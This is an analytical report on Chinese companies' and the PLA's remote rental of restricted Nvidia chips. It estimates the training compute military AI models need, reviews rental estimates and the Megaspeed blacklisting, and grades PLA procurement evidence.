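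Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has gone further, saying the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. McFaul and Bresnick counter it with procurement records, in which they found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including the order for sixteen H100s. The requests prove that the PLA wanted the hardware but not that it received any, and McFaul and Bresnick say their data cannot show how widely the PLA uses the chips.

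The same records partly support Huang's view. Many of the documents require domestic technology, and the Chinese government has issued guidance to limit AI laboratories' use of foreign chips. Most of the chip requests were for machines on the military's own premises, and several were for cloud computing. The best reading of the evidence seems to be that the military cannot depend on American chips in a war but may still find them useful for research in the meantime.

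### What is secret and what is not

The secrecy objection loses much of its force once the military separates its secret data from everything else that goes into a model.

Some data would be too sensitive to put on almost any outside computer. Recordings of a foreign submarine's engine noise reveal what a navy can hear and where it was listening, and missile test results reveal the missile's weaknesses. War plans and intelligence reports are similarly sensitive. A military would want to train on such data in its own facilities, even if its chips were slower.

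Companies sell satellite images, and governments publish some. In 2018 two US defence agencies released xView, a public dataset of about a million labelled objects in satellite images, to encourage research on automatic recognition. A university could use these images to train a good detector of ships, vehicles and buildings without handling any secret data. A navy could then train the detector to recognise particular warships, using its own images on its own machines.

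How much a simulation reveals depends on what it models. Simulating airflow around the true shape of a new missile may reveal the missile's range and speed. A laboratory could keep that work at home and use rented chips to develop its software on textbook wings, which reveal nothing. It could also use rented chips to train simulated drones to fly in formation, as long as the simulation contained no real performance figures or tactics.

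General pre-training involves the fewest secrets, because a civilian developer would use much the same text and images even if no army ever adopted the model. It can also use the most computing. The stage that most needs a large rented cluster is therefore often the one a military would least mind running abroad.

Unclassified work can still reveal a customer's interests or plans. If a customer trained a detector mainly on pictures of one naval base, an observer might guess that the customer was interested in that base, and a sudden large order might suggest a new programme. A military that later buys or downloads a civilian model leaves no such trace at the provider. The objection therefore applies strongly to a military body that rents abroad, less to a university doing publishable research, and hardly at all to the two routes that begin with a civilian developer.

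### Why renting helps development more than combat

A weapon that uses AI in combat usually has to run its model on a chip on board or nearby, partly because its connection to remote computers could be jammed.

Distance is another problem. A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, takes roughly half a second to reach a remote data centre and return, excluding computing time. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers nearly half a kilometre in that time. Other connections are faster, but a drone that transmits video continuously also emits a radio signal that the enemy can use to locate it.

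The chips that people rent for training would not fit in most weapons. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. The battery of a small camera drone holds about 80 watt-hours, which would run the chip for about seven minutes if the propellers used none of it. Engineers instead put a small model on a low-power chip. They can shrink a larger model by storing its weights less precisely, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. A drone could therefore benefit from a large model trained on rented chips even if it could not run that model itself.

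A headquarters has more power, more space and often better connections, so it could run a model remotely for work such as sorting intelligence. Running the model this way would expose more than training it does. An observer learns roughly what the customer is building from training on old satellite pictures, but can see where the headquarters is currently looking when the model runs on new ones, and this exposure continues with every request.

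The provider could also cut off the service on the first day of a war, which would stop any system that had to send requests to the provider's machines. For the same reason, a military could not count on rented chips to update its models during the fighting. If an enemy changed its decoys or camouflage, the military would need to retrain quickly on new battlefield images, which are among the data it would least want to send abroad.

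## How much computing does military AI training need?

Most specialised military models need very little computing to train, far less than the largest general-purpose models. A small detector that finds radars in photographs of warships takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ operations (FLOP). The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten billion times as many. Newer models whose developers publish no figures may have taken more. Adapting an existing language model for intelligence or command work falls between these extremes and often needs only one or two rented servers.

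### A rule of thumb and one server

Engineers estimate the size of a language model's training run with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words it reads. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more per weight.

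Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own documents. The job takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰, floating-point operations. A server with eight H200s, the kind that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented in 2026, has a theoretical 16-bit peak of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, the server would finish in about 37 hours.

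Forty per cent is optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning on the H800, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. At 15 per cent, the laboratory would wait four days.

It would pay little in either case. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses a price of $2.00 per chip-hour, close to the year's median on-demand price for the project's GPU, and Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00. Prices vary with the chip and contract length, but at $2 the 37-hour job costs about $590.

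Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights count in the formula. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights but activates only 49 billion for each token. Training it on a billion tokens therefore takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Detectors for drone and satellite images

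Training a published object detector often takes only one modest chip. *YOLO-Drone* (2025) describes a detector for small objects in drone pictures, trained with 100 passes through 6,471 images. The training used a single Nvidia T4 in Google Colab, a service that rents out computing through a web browser. *DGE-YOLO* (2025) describes a detector that finds cars, trucks and buses in paired colour and infrared images. It was trained with 300 passes through 17,990 pairs on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. Both are civilian projects, but an army looking for vehicles from a drone has much the same problem.

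A more plainly military case involves *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin that takes its name from a Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. It labels the radars and missile launchers on American and allied warships. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, think it probably came from ShanghaiTech University but could not establish its purpose. They trained a standard detector, YOLOv8-large, on 557 of its images for 200 passes, using ten Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016.

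The paper gives no FLOP total, but it is easy to estimate. YOLOv8-large does about 165 billion operations on one image of the size used, and training takes roughly three times as many per image. The whole run therefore took about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In theory the H200 server could do that in 17 seconds, though in practice loading images and starting up would take longer.

Larger image models can be more accurate, but they are less suited to small drones. Gupta and colleagues expected the Chinese navy to use simpler detectors.

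### Agents trained in simulation

A military might train a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulator to fly a drone or coordinate a group of them, with software rewarding good results. No standard figure seems to have been published for how much computing such military agents need, and their size depends heavily on the inputs they must process and the decisions they must make.

Suppose an agent has a million weights and receives numbers such as position and speed rather than video. If it makes a billion decisions in simulation and the training software uses each one ten times, training takes 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the same rule of thumb, about as much as the warship detector. An agent with a hundred times as many weights and ten times as many decisions would need 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still less than adapting the 70-billion-parameter language model.

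Agents that learn to play complex games have used far more computing than these examples. But Epoch AI searched for game-playing systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found no publicly disclosed ones.

FLOP totals also leave out much of the work, because the simulator must calculate what happens after every action. Many simulators run on ordinary processors, and the AI chips sit idle until they finish. The PLA unit that advertised in July 2024 for a supplier with V100 or A100 chips also wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, according to McFaul and Bresnick. A core is one of the processing units inside an ordinary processor, so the request probably included much simulation or other conventional computing. Export limits on AI chips do little to restrict that part of the work.

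### Language models for intelligence and command

Developers of military language models usually start with a general model that someone else has trained. The smallest published example here, from *Train the Trainers* (2026), is a model adapted to assess soldiers' mental health in battlefield conditions. The adaptation took 5.65 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about eight minutes on one A100. It used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

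In *SALUTE*, a more ambitious study, Park, In and colleagues (2026) further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-8B on American military doctrine and government documents, then taught it to answer questions about doctrine and defence news. The South Korean defence company Hanwha Systems provided most of their funding. The training took about 166 chip-hours on two or three of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200s. Even at $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $830.

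The adapted model scored 86 per cent on their multiple-choice test, compared with 78 per cent for a general Qwen model almost four times its size and 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. The comparison somewhat favours the adapted model because the same procedure generated its training examples and the test questions, though from different source texts.

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) report a stronger result in *EdgeRunner 20B*. Their American company fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The adapted model matched or beat GPT-5 in ten of twelve comparisons, across four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. Three of the tests had fewer than 450 questions, too few to detect modest differences, so a tie on them is weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On the fourth, which had 5,000 questions,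 the adapted model beat GPT-5 at two levels of effort and lost at one.

FitzGerald and colleagues don't give a compute total. The model uses about 3.6 billion of its 21 billion weights for each token. Their software packed records into sequences of 4,096 tokens. If every record had filled a whole sequence, ten passes through the data would have taken about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or five days on the H200 server. Question-and-answer records are normally much shorter, so the real figure was probably far lower.

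These models mostly answered questions about published doctrine, medicine and procedures. A model that plans an operation or weighs conflicting intelligence reports might need more training or a better general model to start from.

### Frontier models from scratch

Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting an existing one. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a fairly small general language model whose training took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and about 250,000 chip-hours, mostly on A100s, at an estimated cost of €500,000. The FLOP count is over a hundred times that of the 70-billion-parameter adaptation.

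Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3. The GPT-4 estimate is less precise than the other two. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so they soon exceed any fixed threshold. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

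The table shows how long the same eight-H200 server would take to perform each of these totals and how much it would cost to rent, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed and each costs $2 an hour.

| Training job | FLOP | Time on one server | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship-part detector (estimate) | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 17 seconds | Under $1 |
| Simulated agents (two examples) | 6 × 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁹ | 19 seconds and 5 hours | Under $1 and $84 |
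| 70-billion-parameter model adapted on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 37 hours | $590 |
| Small general model from scratch | 5.7 × 10²² | 7 months | $80,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210 years | $29 million |
| A 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | $140 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 years | $700 million |

A developer would train each of the last three models on thousands of chips rented at once, paying roughly the same total for the chip-hours. A single server could not hold models of that size.

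### What 2,300 Blackwell chips could do

Tan judges that 2,300 Blackwell chips, the number that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented, are enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. The claim about fine-tuning is clearly right, but whether the claim about training is right depends on what counts as a frontier model.

A B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second without the sparsity shortcut. At 40 per cent of that speed, 2,300 of them would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, which is probably low for a Blackwell, renting them would cost about $10 million.

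That is three-quarters of the estimated computing used to train GPT-4. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. The 2,300 Blackwells would need just under four months to match that, with less than a tenth as many chips.

The GPUs that INF Tech rented would need nearly eight years to do as much computing as went into training Grok 4. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, 87 times as many as INF Tech rented. Lee (2025) found that the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. Tan is therefore right about the most expensive models.

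But a developer can build a capable general model with much less computing. Epoch AI puts the training compute for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the 2,300 chips could do in about 44 days. In 90 days, they could train a model that activates 49 billion weights per token, like DeepSeek's, on 55 trillion tokens. Epoch's figure for Llama 3.1-405B implies that it was trained on about 16 trillion. A cluster of this size could therefore plausibly pre-train a strong general model, though not one that competes with the largest American ones.

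### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 37-hour example does not account for memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes. Eight H200s hold 1,128, which leaves almost no room for intermediate results. The laboratory would have to rent a second server or use a method that saves memory, such as LoRA. In *Train the Trainers*, LoRA added only about one gigabyte to the 6.7 that the loaded model occupied.

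Memory determines how many chips a state would have to rent to adapt DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model. Adapting all the weights in the ordinary way would take the combined memory of at least 182 H200s, which could process a billion tokens in little more than an hour. Because the chips constantly exchange results, 182 of them spread across several providers would be a poor substitute for one cluster.

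Real jobs often run less efficiently than the example assumes. The final stages of training in *EngGPT2*, including fine-tuning, took 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than the 70-billion-parameter job, but used about 4,000 chip-hours, which works out to roughly 8 per cent of an A100's peak speed. If the H200 server also ran at 8 per cent of its peak speed, it would need more than a week for the 70-billion-parameter job instead of 37 hours.

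Developers also rarely get a model right the first time. FitzGerald and colleagues did over 40 full fine-tuning runs, most of them with a single pass through the data to save computing. Forty runs of the 70-billion-parameter job would cost about $24,000, which is little for a military laboratory. Extra runs matter far more for general models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they made up 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. A company that rented 2,300 chips for 90 days to develop a new model would probably spend much of that time on experiments, though it could skip some of them by copying published methods.

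Good data may be harder to get than chips. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public documents and had about 107 million tokens left after filtering, roughly a tenth of the billion in the worked example. The warship detector had a worse shortage. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on pictures from the original dataset, but only 0.45 on realistic computer-generated views of a destroyer, where it found about a quarter of the radars and launchers. Gupta and colleagues concluded that no military was likely to field the detector. More computing would not have helped much, since accuracy stopped improving after about 150 of the 200 training passes. The detector needed more varied pictures, which a navy can collect with its own drones and satellites.

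Training also takes skilled people, and some jobs need more skill than others. Gupta and colleagues thought an undergraduate could have assembled the warship dataset, and free software automates most of the process of training a detector. But keeping thousands of chips working on the same model for three months takes an experienced engineering team.

### Why limits on frontier training miss most military models

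President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models it treated as a possible danger to national security. The 70-billion-parameter adaptation takes about 1/240,000 as many operations. The November 2026 rule counts chips instead of operations, but a renter just under its limit of 12 million TPP could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, enough to repeat that adaptation more than 5,000 times.

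Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that such thresholds direct attention to the wrong systems. They point to Ukrainian forces, which use models with only millions of weights on Nvidia Jetson Orins, small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. This comparison covers the chips that run the models, but models that small normally need little computing to train as well. Their other example, the *Zhousidun* dataset, is less persuasive because Gupta's own earlier test produced a detector too weak to use. They would test what a system can do instead of measuring how much computing went into it. That makes sense for a finished model, but it offers little help to a cloud provider whose customer has not trained the model yet.

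The government could set a much lower limit, but to catch a job of 300 chip-hours it would have to check almost every research group that rents a server for a weekend. Even then, a laboratory could do the work on a few chips of its own.

Limits on large training runs can still affect military AI, because militaries adapt general models that are trained in such runs. The adaptation costs $590 only because another organisation has already paid for the pre-training. Pre-training Qwen-2.5 72B took about 19,000 times as much computing as the 70-billion-parameter adaptation. For this reason, McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies would also slow the PLA.

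## Who has rented restricted chips, and how many?

Chinese technology companies have rented restricted Nvidia chips on a large scale, and until November 2026 most lawyers and analysts thought this was legal. The best-known customers are Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and INF Tech. The more realistic estimates of the total range from the equivalent of about 600,000 to 1.8 million H100s, but no public record gives the true figure. All the rentals in this section are commercial, so they are evidence that a Chinese customer can get a great deal of computing this way, but not that any military has done so.

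### INF Tech in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. According to Tan, the company was training AI systems for finance and science.

Nvidia made the chips, a data centre in Indonesia housed them, and INF Tech, the customer in Shanghai, used them over the internet. The headquarters test did not cover INF Tech's rental because the company never received the chips.

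"Scientific" is a broad word, and it could cover work that interests an army. Nothing in Tan's account points to a military customer, though.

### Tencent in Japan

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, made a much larger deal in December 2025, agreeing to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan.

That comes to $80,000 per chip, which would pay for about four and a half years of continuous use at $2 per chip-hour, and nearly two years even at $5. Tencent was evidently reserving the chips for years rather than for a single project.

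If all 15,000 chips worked on one model at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, five times the estimated total used to train GPT-4. They would need about 14 months to match the total for Grok 4. Tencent's cluster could train a model that needs far more computation than INF Tech's cluster could handle, though Tencent may use much of it to run finished models for its customers.

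Tencent told Reuters that its purchases and leases of computing comply with the law, including export controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

### ByteDance and Alibaba in South-East Asia

Tan writes that ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Alibaba have both trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. The number of chips is less certain than in the other two cases.

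ByteDance's best-known site is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and involves the American cloud company Oracle. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, treats the size of this cluster as the biggest unknown in its count of rented chips. It also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Nvidia through the provider Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk had to use a range of possible sizes for Alibaba's projects across the region.

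Tan writes that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's computing capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

BIS's 2009 letter applies poorly to a long reservation of a whole cluster, so the largest rentals may have had a weaker legal basis than small ones, even though the law set no limit on size.

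These companies' models could still reach the Chinese military later. McFaul and Bresnick found that PLA units had asked for Alibaba's models, and the US government has alleged that some large Chinese technology firms have military ties. Neither the requests nor the allegation shows what a company did with a particular rented cluster.

### Megaspeed: renting or smuggling?

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese games company. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, cites Bloomberg and New York Times reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. C4ADS puts the imports at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025.

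That figure doesn't include a chip count, but a rough estimate is possible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses a price of around $400,000 to identify AI servers in trade statistics. If Megaspeed spent the whole sum on servers at that price, with eight chips in each, it imported about 11,500 servers and 92,000 chips.

There are at least three things Megaspeed could have done with them:

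- It could have kept the chips in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, which most lawyers considered legal at the time.
- It could have kept them there while its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Shipping the chips to Megaspeed would then have needed a licence from November 2023, even if they never moved again.
- It could have sent them on to China, which would be smuggling.

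A customs record of chips arriving in Malaysia fits all three. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to locate the chips and find out who owns the company. US investigators have been looking into both questions for more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). C4ADS says only that the owners "may have ties" to China, which alone would not meet the headquarters test.

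The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises. Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges.

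The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after criticism from lawmakers and officials. Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with US export controls.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not state that any diversion had happened. The timing is also a weak guide to the strength of the evidence. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce delayed the listing for months and paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

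Rogelberg (2026) writes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Megaspeed is suspected of funnelling at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. That is more than C4ADS's total for Megaspeed's imports through the end of 2025, so the figure must cover a longer period or use a different count.

One of the six other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) says it has business ties to Megaspeed. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied diverting any restricted chips (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Business ties alone do not establish that Alibaba rented its training chips from Megaspeed.

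The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy more chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted even that, because BIS left out a footnote it normally uses to cover chips made abroad. BIS disagreed and said that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever they were made. The listing probably did not stop Megaspeed from renting out the chips it already had, because the Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, but Megaspeed would have trouble getting spare parts and software from American suppliers.

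### Counting in H100-equivalents

To estimate the total, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk takes this method from Epoch AI and counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells count as about 5,750 H100-equivalents and Tencent's 15,000 as about 37,500.

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but crude unit, because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. It also causes confusion in the press and in policy debates. The figure of 670,000 that has circulated since May 2026 is in H100-equivalents, and would amount to only about 270,000 chips if all the rented chips were Blackwells.

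### ChinaTalk's estimate: about one million

ChinaTalk puts China's remote access at 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This was the largest of the four sources of Chinese computing it looked at:

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented or otherwise used remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
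| Smuggled | 452,000 |

Together they total about 2.8 million, roughly an eighth to a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold.

ChinaTalk produced the rental figure with a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, an analyst gives each uncertain quantity, such as the number of chips in Johor, a range of plausible values. A program then picks a random value from each range, adds the values up, and repeats this many thousands of times. The estimate is the middle of the results, with a range based on their spread.

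ChinaTalk's estimate included ByteDance's, Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in South-East Asia. It used a narrow range for INF Tech because that company's chip count was known. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

Running the program thousands of times does not make these inputs more accurate. The multiplier in particular is a guess, and it scales the whole total. The two deals with firm numbers, INF Tech's and Tencent's, make up only about 4 per cent of the median, so nearly all of it depends on clusters of uncertain size and the allowance for unknown ones.

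Estimates like these can be unstable. After news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk's author raised the lower limit of the smuggling estimate for 2025, and the median rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Discovering one large rental could change the rental estimate just as much.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the computing that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two authors worked independently, so their agreement somewhat supports the total. It is much weaker evidence for the rental figure, because an overestimate of rentals could cancel out an underestimate of smuggling or domestic production.

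### King's estimate: 670,000 to nine million

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (22 May 2026), Cassia King of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated how much computing Chinese companies could possibly rent and how much they were reported to rent.

For the upper bound, King began with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds left about 16 million, and subtracting the computing that American frontier AI labs use left about 11 million. Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers reduced the total to about nine million. This is the entire commercial market, so Chinese companies could reach it only if nobody else rented any chips. King calls this upper bound "outsized" compared with what has been reported.

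The lower bound of 670,000 comes from journalists' reports of Chinese rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. The 670,000 figure may be too low because it leaves out unreported deals, or too high if some reports describe clusters that providers had announced but not yet built.

King's lower bound is fairly close to ChinaTalk's median, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because both estimates draw on public reports about Chinese companies' rentals. They probably include many of the same deals and mistakes.

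King and ChinaTalk also disagree about how much renting matters. King writes that even a modest share of US cloud computing could be adding over 60 per cent to China's AI computing. By ChinaTalk's figures for the chips inside China, another 670,000 would add only about 37 per cent. ChinaTalk evidently counts many more smuggled or Chinese-made chips than King does.

### How much of it is in the United States?

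The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, published a third estimate in December 2026. It found that about 13 per cent of China's remote access came from data centres in the United States, according to Rogelberg. ByteDance accounted for most of that. The Center expected the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of the year, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

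These figures allow a rough check on the others. Sixty thousand Blackwells are about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If ByteDance accounts for more than half of the American share, and if the 13 per cent figure also applies at the end of 2026, the worldwide total is between 1.2 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents. That is higher than ChinaTalk's median, but it is for a later date, and Chinese companies were renting more over time.

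| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | Press reports of rentals |
| ChinaTalk | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Simulation of known clusters, with an allowance for unknown ones |
| Center for Technology and Statecraft | 1.2 to 2.3 million, implied | US share and ByteDance's part of it |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | All chips on the rental market |

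Some of the American computing may serve TikTok's US business rather than Chinese AI models. Rogelberg points out that ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of that business.

The ranges are wide mainly because the companies that know the figures have not published them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served firms with headquarters in China, and none would say. It knows even less about smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, though it heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for capacity.

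### Is a rented chip as useful as an owned one?

ChinaTalk says that Chinese companies probably cannot use this pool of chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. That would be an important caveat if it were right.

This is true of the pool as a whole, since a company could not easily train one model on a million chips scattered across Malaysia, Japan and Texas. But the scattering does not prevent training inside a single large cluster. A reader commenting on the article made much the same objection, and suggested that rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle to training there.

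Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and possessing them. That seems about right for training. But the largest model a Chinese company could train depends on the size of its biggest cluster, so the total number of rented chips is a poor guide to it.

### The August review and the November rush

In the summer of 2026, the US government was still trying to find out who was renting which chips. Bloomberg reported on 7 August that BIS's enforcement staff had begun to review how Chinese AI companies reached Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two lists the staff were compiling: countries where black markets moved chips into China, and countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement team because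 remote use was not in itself illegal.

The review followed the July release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models on benchmarks. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also describes a US government allegation that the company both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. If the allegation is correct, Moonshot used both an illegal source of computing and a probably legal one, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed to the model.

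By November, Chinese companies expected the legal route to close. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers. Three days later, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were rushing to secure capacity abroad because they feared the scandal at Nvidia would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity, some companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in South-East Asia.

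Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, who mostly described discussions and enquiries. Their accounts are good evidence that Chinese companies valued rented chips, but they do not establish that the companies signed any new contracts.

BIS issued its remote-access rule on 19 November, a week after the Reuters report. Nanos and colleagues reported that by early December, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

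## Is there evidence that a military or its laboratories have rented chips?

Yes, there is evidence of rentals through suppliers in China. A branch of the PLA has awarded a contract for GPU time in a Chinese data centre, and a blacklisted university that does missile research has contracts with Chinese companies to rent restricted Nvidia chips. No public record identifies a military body that rented restricted chips from a foreign provider or links a particular rented chip to a finished piece of military work.

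Most of the evidence comes from procurement notices, which the PLA and other Chinese public bodies post online to find suppliers and announce the winners. What a notice can establish depends on when the buyer posts it, so it helps to grade each case:

- **Sought:** a buyer asked for chips or computing.
- **Contracted:** the buyer chose a supplier or agreed a deal.
- **Delivered:** there is evidence that the buyer received the chips or could log in to them.
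- **Used for military work:** there is evidence of the military task that the computing served.

Public claims are often stronger than the records behind them. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, titled a 2026 press release *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*. But the underlying records show that suppliers agreed to deliver the chips and don't document the final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

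### Eleven customers in 2023 and 2024

The best early evidence on renting is a 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found that at least 11 state-linked bodies had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Seven wanted restricted chips, three wanted AI models that their makers do not offer in China, and one, Zhejiang Lab, wanted more computing power for its own language model.

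| Customer | What it wanted | Sum (yuan) | Supplier | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Amazon account with A100 and H100 servers | 200,000 | Yunda Technology | Contracted |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Amazon account with access to over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei | Contracted; Amazon denies that restricted chips were involved |
| Zhejiang Lab | Amazon computing | 184,000 | None | Sought, then dropped |
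| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Overseas Amazon account to use Anthropic's Claude 3 | 600,000 | Not given | Contracted |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Contracted |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing | Contracted |
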